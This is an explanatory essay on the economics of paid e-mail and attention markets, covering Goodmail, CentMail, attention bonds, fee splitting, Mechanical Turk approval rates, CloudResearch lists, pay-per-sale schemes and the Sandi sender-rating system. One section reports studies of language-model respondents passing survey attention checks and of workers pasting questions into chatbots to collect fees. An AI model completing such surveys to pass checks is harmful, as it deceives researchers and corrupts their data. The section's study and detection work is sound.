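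Marshall Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of the attention bond, was less worried. He told BU Today that users who feared they were missing legitimate mail would switch to another provider. But users would first have to notice that mail was missing, which is hard when it never arrives. When Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Roadrunner later joined Goodmail, EFF added that many of their customers had never chosen an e-mail provider and just used the address that came with their broadband.

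A provider that receives part of the fee also gains from letting in more paid mail. It earns the same whether the recipient reads a message, deletes it or no longer uses the mailbox. Van Alstyne expected less fraud but more advertising. EFF's *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* reports that one certified message EFF saw after the launch was a promotion for the retailer Overstock.com.

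Yahoo gave up some of this income by accepting only transactional mail, such as bank statements. Levine, in *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, thought few advertisements were worth an extra penny anyway. But a bank would find a penny cheap if it could stop posting paper statements at 50 cents or more each.

### Why Goodmail closed

AOL switched the system on in early May 2006. The campaigners then asked other providers to promise not to take money for e-mail, in a letter reproduced in MacTech's *DearAOL.com Coalition members* (2006). They eventually reached a kind of truce with AOL and Yahoo. Both companies promised to keep their free lists of approved senders, which were based on how senders behaved, not on what they paid.

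That promise protected senders who didn't pay, but it also gave good senders less reason to pay. In the formula, it keeps d high. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) reports, from experience in the business, that companies that sent good mail were reaching the inbox without help. For a time Goodmail gave its service away to customers of some partner firms, but staff there said they still had trouble getting anyone to use it.

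Yahoo ended its deal with Goodmail in February 2010 because it could offer the same features itself, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*. Goodmail closed a year later. Netimperative reports that Goodmail's chief executive, Daniel Dreymann, blamed a buyer who had pulled out at the last minute and said he could not sustain the losses. Both explanations can be true, but Goodmail would not have needed a buyer to survive if it had been healthy. Goodmail had trouble giving the service away, which suggests that the price was not the main problem, though setting up the service also took some work.

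### A penny for charity

A provider that keeps the fee may have a reason to let in unwanted mail. A charity seems a safer recipient because it runs no mailboxes. In CentMail, which Goel and colleagues designed at Yahoo's research laboratory, senders give one cent per message to a charity they choose. A line at the end of the message names the charity. The recipient's e-mail program looks up on CentMail's server how much the sender gave and how many people have already checked the same stamp. A $1 donation covers the first 100 recipients, and the message counts as unstamped for any others.

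Goel and colleagues considered whether a scheme like CentMail could encourage people to present themselves as "spam bait". They think this is a more serious problem for schemes that pay recipients, and say CentMail minimises it by letting the sender choose the charity.

It matters that the recipient doesn't choose the charity. Suppose she gives $100 a year to an animal shelter. If she could direct the penny from each message to the shelter, 10,000 messages from advertisers would replace her donation, and she could spend the $100 on herself. She would be as well off as if the advertisers had paid her in cash.

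Paying a charity also gives senders a reason to join early. Most e-mail postage costs the first users money and doesn't benefit them until recipients start checking stamps. CentMail users can promote a cause to their friends from the first day, and perhaps persuade an employer to match their donations.

### When the donation was coming anyway

The same substitution makes the stamps free for many senders. Goel and colleagues cite figures that 89 percent of American households give to charity, with a median of about $100 a year. A household that would have given $100 anyway gets 10,000 stamps at no extra cost.

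For such a household, the stamps deter nothing until they use up the money it already planned to donate, but they do limit how much it can send. A million messages require $10,000 in stamps, and few spammers were already planning to donate that much. Even if the hypothetical spammer who earns 0.025 cents per message valued each donated cent at 0.9 cents, each stamp would still cost him a net 0.1 cents, four times what he earns.

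A company that already gives $1 million a year to charity could use CentMail to stamp 100 million advertisements without spending anything extra. Goel and colleagues intended CentMail mainly for individuals writing to somebody for the first time, and would let established bulk senders rely on their record instead. But recipients who trust every stamped message would also accept the company's advertisements.

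People with spare stamps might also sell them to spammers. Goel and colleagues think this unlikely because the stamps could be traced to the seller. The seller would also earn very little, because our spammer can't pay more than 0.025 cents per stamp, or $1.25 for 5,000.

CentMail handles hijacked computers better than Zmail does. A criminal who steals someone's password can use up their stamps, but the money goes to charity, not to the criminal. Most people would have only $5 or $10 in their account.

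### Giving away the attention bond

Loder and colleagues suggest doing something similar with attention bonds. Each recipient would still set her own bond and decide whether the sender loses it, but the money would go to a charity, the government or other users. They credit the idea to an anonymous reviewer.

A fee the recipient does not keep removes the reason to lie in the earlier example, where anglers posed as gardeners to collect larger bonds. Without the money, an honest angler still gains two cents from a message about fishing, after subtracting the cost of reading it. If she poses as a gardener, she loses three cents on each message about spades. People with no hobby would also lose three cents per message, so they stay away.

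A recipient who can't keep the deposit also has little reason to claim it for a message she disliked. If pressing the button to claim it takes a second, she gives up half a cent's worth of time and gains nothing, except perhaps fewer messages from that sender. Most of the benefit goes to other people he might have written to. If everybody just deletes unwanted messages, spammers get their deposits back and are not deterred.

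Sharing the money among other users would at least compensate people on average. But where accounts are easy to create, a recipient could claim a deposit with one account and receive part of it with another, and the more accounts she has, the larger her share. Giving the money to a charity she didn't choose avoids this.

### Messages she would read only for money

Loder and colleagues think redirected bonds might produce the best possible result, but only if messages that are valuable to senders are also valuable to the matching recipients, and worth more to them than the effort of reading. The idea fails if a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient, or if recipients can use filters to refuse messages that aren't worth their time.

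In the earlier example of the bond and the perfect filter, the total gain was 2.4 cents per potential message when the recipient kept a six-cent bond. If the bond goes to charity instead, she loses two cents on the average message, which is worth one cent to her and takes three cents' worth of time to read. She will ask for at least ten cents, the most a sender can gain, so nobody will write, the total gain will fall to zero and the charity will get nothing.

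Fees the recipient does not keep therefore work best for messages that recipients would be glad to get without payment but might miss among the rest, such as a letter from a long-lost friend. They work less well for surveys, because the payment is all that a person gets from filling one in.

Recipients also lose the direct benefit that Zmail relied on to attract them. CentMail offers recipients a more accurate spam filter, but only after many senders have joined.

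### Splitting the fee

A compromise is to charge the sender enough to deter him, pay the recipient just enough to make reading worthwhile, and give the rest to charity. As with Zmail, f is the fee, q the recipient's share and k the cost of claiming one payment. An honest recipient is willing to read if her payment covers the gap between the cost of reading, c_r, and what the message is worth to her, r. The payment must also stay below k to keep fee-seeking recipients away, so a split works if

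c_r − r < q × f < k.

In the example, the gap is two cents. If the recipient has to spend five seconds on each message to claim her payment, k is about 2.6 cents, so any payment between 2 and 2.6 cents would work, which is 33 to 43 percent of a six-cent fee. If she got the whole six cents, people with no interest in the messages would sign up too.

The range disappears once claiming becomes easy. When the provider credits payments automatically, k is 0.075 cents, and for someone who runs 1,000 accounts with software it is 0.012 cents. Any payment large enough to compensate an honest reader is then far more than enough to attract people who collect paid messages they do not want.

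If the sender could pay only people who had really read the message, a fee-seeking recipient would have to spend three cents' worth of time on it, just as an honest reader does. A payment between two and three cents would then be enough for the honest reader but too little to attract the fee-seeker. That range is one cent wide because the message is worth one cent to the honest reader. If it were worth nothing to her, the range would vanish, since both would be reading only for the money.

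Even the one-cent range holds only if everyone's time is equally valuable. Reading the message costs someone whose time is worth half as much only 1.5 cents, so a two-cent payment attracts her even if she has to read every word. To keep her out, the sender needs evidence of her interest that she can't produce just by spending time.

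## Ratings and value signals: lessons from paid online work and pay-per-result advertising

A recipient who only wants the fee can spend time on a message as easily as an honest one can, but she is much less likely to buy anything, so a seller can learn something from whether she orders. Even interested people seldom order, though, and the seller pays for every message while he waits.

### How long one sender takes to find out

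Suppose a seller pays 50 cents per message, and each reply is worth $20 to him. Half of his recipients are interested in his products and reply to 10 percent of his messages. The other half signed up for the money and never reply. At first, he can't tell the two groups apart.

An interested recipient is worth $2 per message on average. As in the newsletter example, a message loses money if the chance that its recipient is interested is below 25 percent. After n messages without a reply, that chance is

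0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1)

where 0.9ⁿ is the chance that an interested recipient stays silent n times in a row. A fee-seeking recipient always does, which is where the 1 comes from.

| Messages without a reply | Chance that the recipient is interested | Interested recipients who are still silent | Paid to each fee-seeking recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | $0 |
| 5 | 37% | 59% | $2.50 |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | $5.00 |
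| 11 | 24% | 31% | $5.50 |
| 34 | 3% | 3% | $17.00 |

The chance that a silent recipient is interested falls below 25 percent only after 11 messages. By then the seller has paid each fee-seeking recipient $5.50. If he drops every silent recipient, he also loses the 31 percent of interested recipients who have not yet responded.

A sender who expects a long relationship should wait even longer before giving up. In this example, one reply proves that a recipient is interested. If he could then send her another 100 messages at an average gain of $1.50 each, the value of her first reply rises from $20 to $170. He should therefore keep sending until the chance that she is interested falls below 3 percent, which takes 34 messages. He then loses very few interested recipients, but each recipient who only wants the fees costs him $17.

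Every other seller has to learn the same thing. If 40 sellers each give up after 11 messages, one fee-seeking account collects $220, but it collects only $5.50 if they pool their records from the start and stop after 11 messages in total. A recipient rating would limit the loss by letting sellers share what they learn. It is a score that senders give a recipient for how genuine or useful the contact proved. In 2003, *GridEmail* listed the recipient's trust and reputation among the qualities that could distinguish classes of message service.

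Pooling works less well if sellers share only the fact that a recipient didn't reply, since an honest gardener may ignore 11 offers of fishing tackle. If an honest recipient is interested in only one seller in ten, and nobody knows which, it takes 110 unanswered messages from different sellers to cast as much doubt on her as 11 did before. Sellers would learn faster from more detailed reports, for example that she came to a meeting and asked sensible questions, or that she pasted in the same refusal she had sent to everyone else.

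Ratings with more content can be very informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. The seller in the example needs 28 silent messages to be equally sure about a fee-seeking recipient. But eBay buyers can examine what they bought, whereas a sender often sees nothing.

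### Approval rates on Mechanical Turk

For two decades, payers in online work have rated the people they pay. Amazon's Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005, and more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, according to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Employers, called requesters, posted small tasks such as surveys and data collection. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as its closing date.

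After each task, the requester approved or rejected the work. A rejected worker lost the payment, and her approval rate fell. Other requesters could use that rate to decide whom to admit, and many required at least 95 percent. The rate was therefore a shared rating based on real payments, much like the one the 40 sellers need.

Approval rates on Mechanical Turk stopped working as a sign of good work because the people who posted tasks hardly ever rejected anything. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, report that 49 percent of the researchers who used CloudResearch, a company that helped them run studies on Mechanical Turk, had never rejected a task. Across 40 million tasks, researchers rejected 0.5 percent, although studies of data quality most often find that 8 to 12 percent of survey responses are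 poor. A worker who answers every survey at random can keep a 95 percent approval rate as long as no more than one researcher in 20 rejects the work.

Researchers had decent reasons to be lenient. Many ethics boards forbid them to withhold payment. Checking answers takes time, there is no clear standard for a bad answer, and a researcher who rejects a survey may be punishing someone who did their best. The researcher also gains little from a rejection, because most of the benefit goes to whoever would have hired that worker next.

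*A panel for lemons?* (Matherly, 2019) found a bias towards positive evaluations in five studies with 1,875 workers. The bias made workers' ratings nearly indistinguishable except at the very top, so Matherly advised researchers to require a rating of 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues combined this threshold with a minimum of 1,000 completed tasks and found that fewer than 3,500 American workers on the platform qualified. When nearly everybody has a high rating, a threshold strict enough to exclude careless workers also excludes most of the careful ones.

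*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. This may be because sellers improved, because buyers lowered their standards, or both.

Yet an unfair rejection could do real damage. A worker with 96 approvals in 100 tasks falls below 95 percent after two more rejections and then needs 18 approvals in a row to recover. A worker with 9,600 approvals in 10,000 tasks can have 105 more rejections and stay above 95 percent. The system was therefore harshest on newcomers. Kauffman, who started on the platform in 2015 after a life-altering illness, says it is a full-time job for many of its workers. For them, a rejection that lowered their rating meant losing access to later work as well as the payment for one task.

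### Flags that leave the payment alone

CloudResearch separated ratings from payment. A researcher could pay a worker for bad survey answers and then add the worker to a private list that excluded them from that researcher's future studies. CloudResearch looked for workers whom several researchers had listed. It also gave workers its own test questions and checked for warning signs, such as several attempts from the same device. By 2022 it had approved about 100,000 workers and blocked about 65,000.

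Hauser and colleagues gave the same survey to approved workers, blocked workers, and a standard sample of workers who each had an approval rate of at least 95 percent and at least 100 completed tasks.

| | Approved by CloudResearch | Standard sample | Blocked by CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of six | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of four | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
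| Workers willing to pay more than $20 for a soda | 3% | 19% | 36% |

Several members of the team worked for CloudResearch, which had an interest in a good result. But the team registered the study in advance, and the differences are large. The blocked workers had been getting past a rating system that was supposed to exclude them.

A researcher can flag a worker privately without withholding her pay, and gains nothing by flagging a good worker. But the flagged worker may not know why she sees fewer studies, and she can't dispute a flag she hasn't been told about.

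### Surveys that a language model can fill in

Researchers also use attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should answer correctly. A sender could similarly put a short quiz at the end of an advertisement. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that passed 99.8 percent of quality checks in 6,000 trials. A correct answer therefore no longer shows that a person has read anything. A payment of two to three cents might have been too small to attract someone who had to read every message herself, but it would not deter someone whose software can read it for a fraction of a cent.

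It is less clear how many paid respondents use such programs. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on 5,200 people recruited through ten platforms in 2026. The study detected automated agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent of those from any other platform. Even on Mechanical Turk, the suspicious responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than the agents did.

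Prolific, a competing platform for recruiting research participants, paid for the study and built the detector it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. Zero false alarms in 124 surveys is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4 percent, so the few detections outside Mechanical Turk might all be mistakes. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the threat by mixing up distinct risks.

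*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* is less reassuring. Between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took the tests in person. Some who failed may have been careless humans, since people answering at home for money probably take less care than people in a laboratory, but carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain a failure rate as high as 41 percent.

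People can also answer some questions themselves and give others to a chatbot. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid participants $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They required an approval rate above 98 percent on both platforms, then looked mainly for participants who copied the questions and pasted in answers. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been running many accounts. With about 50 participants per platform, neither percentage is precise, but the same approval rate clearly meant something different on each platform.

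Xu and Malkin then disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk. Fewer participants seemed to use language models, but 29 percent gave useless answers. One wrote "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Disabling copying and pasting made one shortcut harder but didn't make the workers more interested in the survey, so some of them took a different shortcut.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 surveys and other tasks the workers had submitted since December 2022. Although 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, it contributed to only 1 percent of submissions, a share that had not risen over three years. The true rate could be higher,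 because the workers had volunteered their histories and most also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. The rate also depends on the task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly one third in writing-heavy crowd work.

Sehgal and colleagues also found that 21 workers, or 5 percent, made 64 percent of the assisted submissions, about 217 each. Without them, the share of assisted submissions would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. A shared rating that identified these workers would therefore solve most of the problem. But researchers approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the rest. At that rate, a worker with 217 assisted submissions can expect about one rejection. Researchers even approved all 60 assisted submissions for which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Sehgal and colleagues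 recommend combining evidence about each worker across studies, which is roughly what CloudResearch did.

### Bidding for people who might buy

Survey researchers can judge people only by their answers, but a seller can also look at their orders. A recipient-value signal is evidence, such as past purchases or replies, of how much reaching a particular person is worth. A seller who makes $30 on a sale and thinks someone has a 1 in 15 chance of buying can afford to bid up to $2 to reach her. If he thinks the chance is 1 in 1,500, he can afford only two cents.

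ClickZ's *Pay Me Now, Pay Me Later* proposes auctions of this kind for e-mail. Its example is Steven, an imaginary married 34-year-old in Los Angeles who likes Asian antiques and homemade gelato. He accepts up to ten advertisements a month for at least $1 each. Marketers bid $2 to reach him. He receives $1.90, and his e-mail provider keeps ten cents.

Steven could claim interests he doesn't have, as users could in Boxbe's profiles, and the auction makes this worse by showing everyone which interests are worth claiming. His limit of ten messages a month caps his income from one account at $19, but it also gives him a reason to open a second account.

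Past purchases are harder to fake, though not impossible. If buying one $5 vase would put Steven in the expensive group, he could earn up to $228 a year from it. A bidder should therefore consider how much a recipient has spent, excluding returns, and give older purchases less weight. The signal is reliable only if it costs a fee-seeking recipient more to produce than it earns her in extra fees.

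### Paying only when somebody buys

Sellers can avoid guessing by paying recipients after the sale. The seller in the first example could pay $5 per order instead of 50 cents per message. Interested recipients order in response to one message in ten, so they would still earn an average of 50 cents per message, while recipients who only want the fee would earn nothing because they don't order.

But unwanted messages then cost the sender nothing, as with Earn.com's payment per reply. The problem is greater here because nobody will place a $20 order just to punish him.

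A mixture does better, such as two cents for each message and another $4.80 for each order. Interested recipients still earn an average of 50 cents per message. Fee-seeking recipients earn two cents, which is less than the 2.6 cents' worth of time it takes to claim the money by hand. The seller earns an average of $1.52 from each message to an interested recipient, before the two-cent fee, so he breaks even if only 1.3 percent of his recipients are interested, down from 25 percent. A sender who expects one sale per 10,000 messages would lose money.

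Someone with 1,000 automated accounts would still collect the two cents, and an honest recipient who decides not to buy would still be underpaid. The mixture mostly pays people for having money to spend, and it is useless for messages that aren't selling anything.

The recipient also has to trust the seller to report the sale. If she reads his message about a lamp on Monday and buys the lamp in his shop two weeks later, he may not connect the two, or may choose not to report the sale. An independent payment company could match the purchase to the message, but it would then know what she reads and buys.

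Fee-seeking recipients can also exploit rewards for signing up. If a film service costs $8 a month and pays new subscribers $10, a recipient can pay for one month, collect the reward, cancel and keep $2. If the first month is free, she keeps all $10, and she can do it again with a new address. If a subscriber who stays is worth $30 to the company before the reward, the company loses money when more than two thirds of sign-ups are like hers.

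The company could pay the reward after the third monthly payment. She would then have to spend $24 to collect $10. In general, false sign-ups aren't worthwhile if the reward is smaller than the amount the subscriber has paid and can't get back. A thief could get around this by paying with somebody else's card, and the owner may not notice for weeks. But a reward that arrives after three months gives recipients little reason to read a message today.

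### Rating senders instead

Recipients can also rate senders. *Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for messages between strangers, such as a recruiter and a possible candidate.

1. A sender asks a central server for a tag, which contains a rough version of his score and works for one recipient.
2. He attaches the tag to his message. The recipient sees the score and decides whether to read on.
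3. If she finds the message inappropriate, she sends the tag back to the server. The server counts each tag only once.
4. At the end of a fixed period, the server lowers the sender's score if he received too many reports. Otherwise his score gradually recovers.

Recipients can complain but cannot give praise, so friends can't inflate a score and ratings can't drift towards top marks as they usually do. The server adds random noise to the number of reports so that a sender can't work out who complained. Durak and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a rational sender who intends to keep using the system will avoid collecting too many reports.

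Sandi makes a sender risk his reputation instead of the money he would risk with an attention bond. Like other schemes that pay recipients nothing, it doesn't attract recipients who want to collect fees, but it also doesn't compensate honest ones. A sender without a record has little reputation to lose. Durak and colleagues leave that problem to other methods, such as phone verification, and assume that each sender has only one or a few accounts.

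They also admit that the system can't recognise malicious reports. For example, employees of a rival company could report every tag they receive. But an ordinary recipient gains nothing from a false complaint, which makes her a more reliable rater than a payer who can save money by complaining.

| System | Who judges whom | What the judge gains from a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk's approval rate | Requester judges worker | Keeps the payment |
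| CloudResearch's private lists | Researcher judges worker | Nothing directly |
| Sandi | Recipient judges sender | Nothing, unless they are rivals |
| Refund for a bad recipient rating | Sender judges recipient | Gets the fee back |

### New accounts and second-hand ones

As with attention bonds, a fee-seeking recipient can replace an account once it has a bad reputation. If a new account costs ten cents, she makes $5.40 from each one, even when the 40 sellers pool their ratings. To deter her, opening an account would have to cost more than $5.50, or the service would have to hold back that much until she had proved genuine.

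Ratings also take time to arrive. If all 40 sellers write to a new account on the same morning, the account earns $20 before any of them has learned anything. A service could limit new accounts to 11 paid messages until the first ratings come in.

Another method is to start with a cheaper trial. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting many people for a first study, then inviting only those who gave good answers to take part in the main study. A seller could similarly pay five cents per message until a recipient's first order and 50 cents after it. Eleven trial messages would then cost him 55 cents per fee-seeking recipient. Honest newcomers would also earn less at first, but they would lose much more if he refused to write to them.

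A good rating gives an account resale value. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who filled in American surveys for money. A service that checks identity only at registration can't tell when an account changes hands, so it needs to check again from time to time, especially before large payments.

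Strict checks exclude honest people too. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults that tested three ways to remove false respondents. Matching names against a national list of registered voters made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people. A paid-message service that required the same proof would lose recipients who have moved house or never registered to vote, including some good customers.

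### Senders who underrate to save money

Each rating should require a real payment, so that only senders who have written to a recipient can rate her. Sandi's single-use tags show one way to do this. But a recipient who wants to collect fees could still fake ratings by opening a sender account, paying herself 50 cents and giving herself top marks. If the service keeps 10 percent, each rating costs her five cents, so 20 ratings cost $1. To prevent this, the service would have to count each sender only once per recipient and also make sender accounts expensive.

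Senders can also abuse ratings by giving bad ones to good recipients. If a bad rating brings a refund, the seller in the first example could accuse every non-buyer of fraud. Only 5 percent of his messages lead to an order, so his average cost would fall from 50 cents per message to 2.5, and honest recipients would get bad records. A bad rating should therefore affect a recipient's future messages but not the fee for the message being rated. If the service does take the fee away from her, it should give the money to charity rather than refund the sender.

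Even without a refund, a seller who finds an excellent customer has a reason to rate her badly, since a bad rating keeps his competitors away and may lower the price of messaging her. The service can compare his ratings with those of other senders. If he calls 80 percent of his recipients fake, and other senders call only 30 percent of the same people fake, the service should give his ratings less weight.

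Other sellers may not bother to rate recipients, because one who has spent $5.50 to expose a fee-seeking recipient gains nothing by telling his rivals. A service could encourage them to by showing other senders' ratings only to those who contribute their own. To prevent inflated ratings, it could ask each sender which three of his last ten contacts were the least useful, so that he can't give everyone top marks. Three recipients would rank low even if all ten were excellent, so a low rank from one sender should carry little weight.

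Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes a different arrangement. If Prolific's software flags a submission as the work of an AI agent, the company credits the researcher with twice the submission's cost. A researcher can't profit by accusing an honest participant, because the software decides. The credit gives Prolific a good reason to keep agents out, but also a reason not to make its software too sensitive. AllAdvantage kept the money whenever it found fraud, so it had the opposite incentive.

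### Appeals

Any rule that drops silent recipients will also drop some honest ones. Of 1,000 people who have ignored 11 messages in the first example, about 240 are interested but have not ordered yet. They need a way to object, but if objecting is free, the other 760 will object too.

The service could offer to keep delivering the messages without payment until the recipient places an order. Someone who likes the seller's products may well accept, despite losing 50 cents a message, while someone who only wants the fee has no reason to. This form of appeal doesn't need a reviewer, but it is unfair to people who want the messages only if they are paid for their time, and it can't correct a false accusation.

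An accused recipient should see the rating and the reason for it, and someone who works for neither side should decide the case. A small deposit would discourage weak appeals. Suppose the deposit is $2 and is refunded if the appeal succeeds. A fee-seeking recipient with a 10 percent chance of winning another $5.50 loses $1.25 on average by appealing, while an honest recipient with an 80 percent chance and $25 of future fees at stake gains almost $20. A recipient's rating could also recover with time, as a sender's score does in Sandi. An account that gets a fresh start once a year can collect only another $5.50 from the pooled sellers each time.

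### What senders should not learn

The more senders know about a recipient, the sooner they can tell whether she is interested, but much of that information can hurt her. Steven's profile contains his age, marital status and city. A record of purchases could reveal an illness or a debt. Even a single score is risky, because one that identifies people who often reply to strangers and spend money with them would help fraudsters as well as honest sellers.

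A service could keep a recipient's history private and tell a sender only whether she meets a certain standard for his kind of product. It could also hide her name until she replies, and delete old ratings. Sandi similarly gives recipients only a rough score, because an exact one might identify the sender.

It could also share ratings only among sellers in the same trade, so that a garden shop never learns how someone responds to loan offers. Sellers would then take longer to identify fee-seeking recipients. If the 40 sellers belong to eight trades of five, each trade has to identify such a recipient separately, and she collects $44, compared with $5.50 if all 40 share ratings and $220 if none do.
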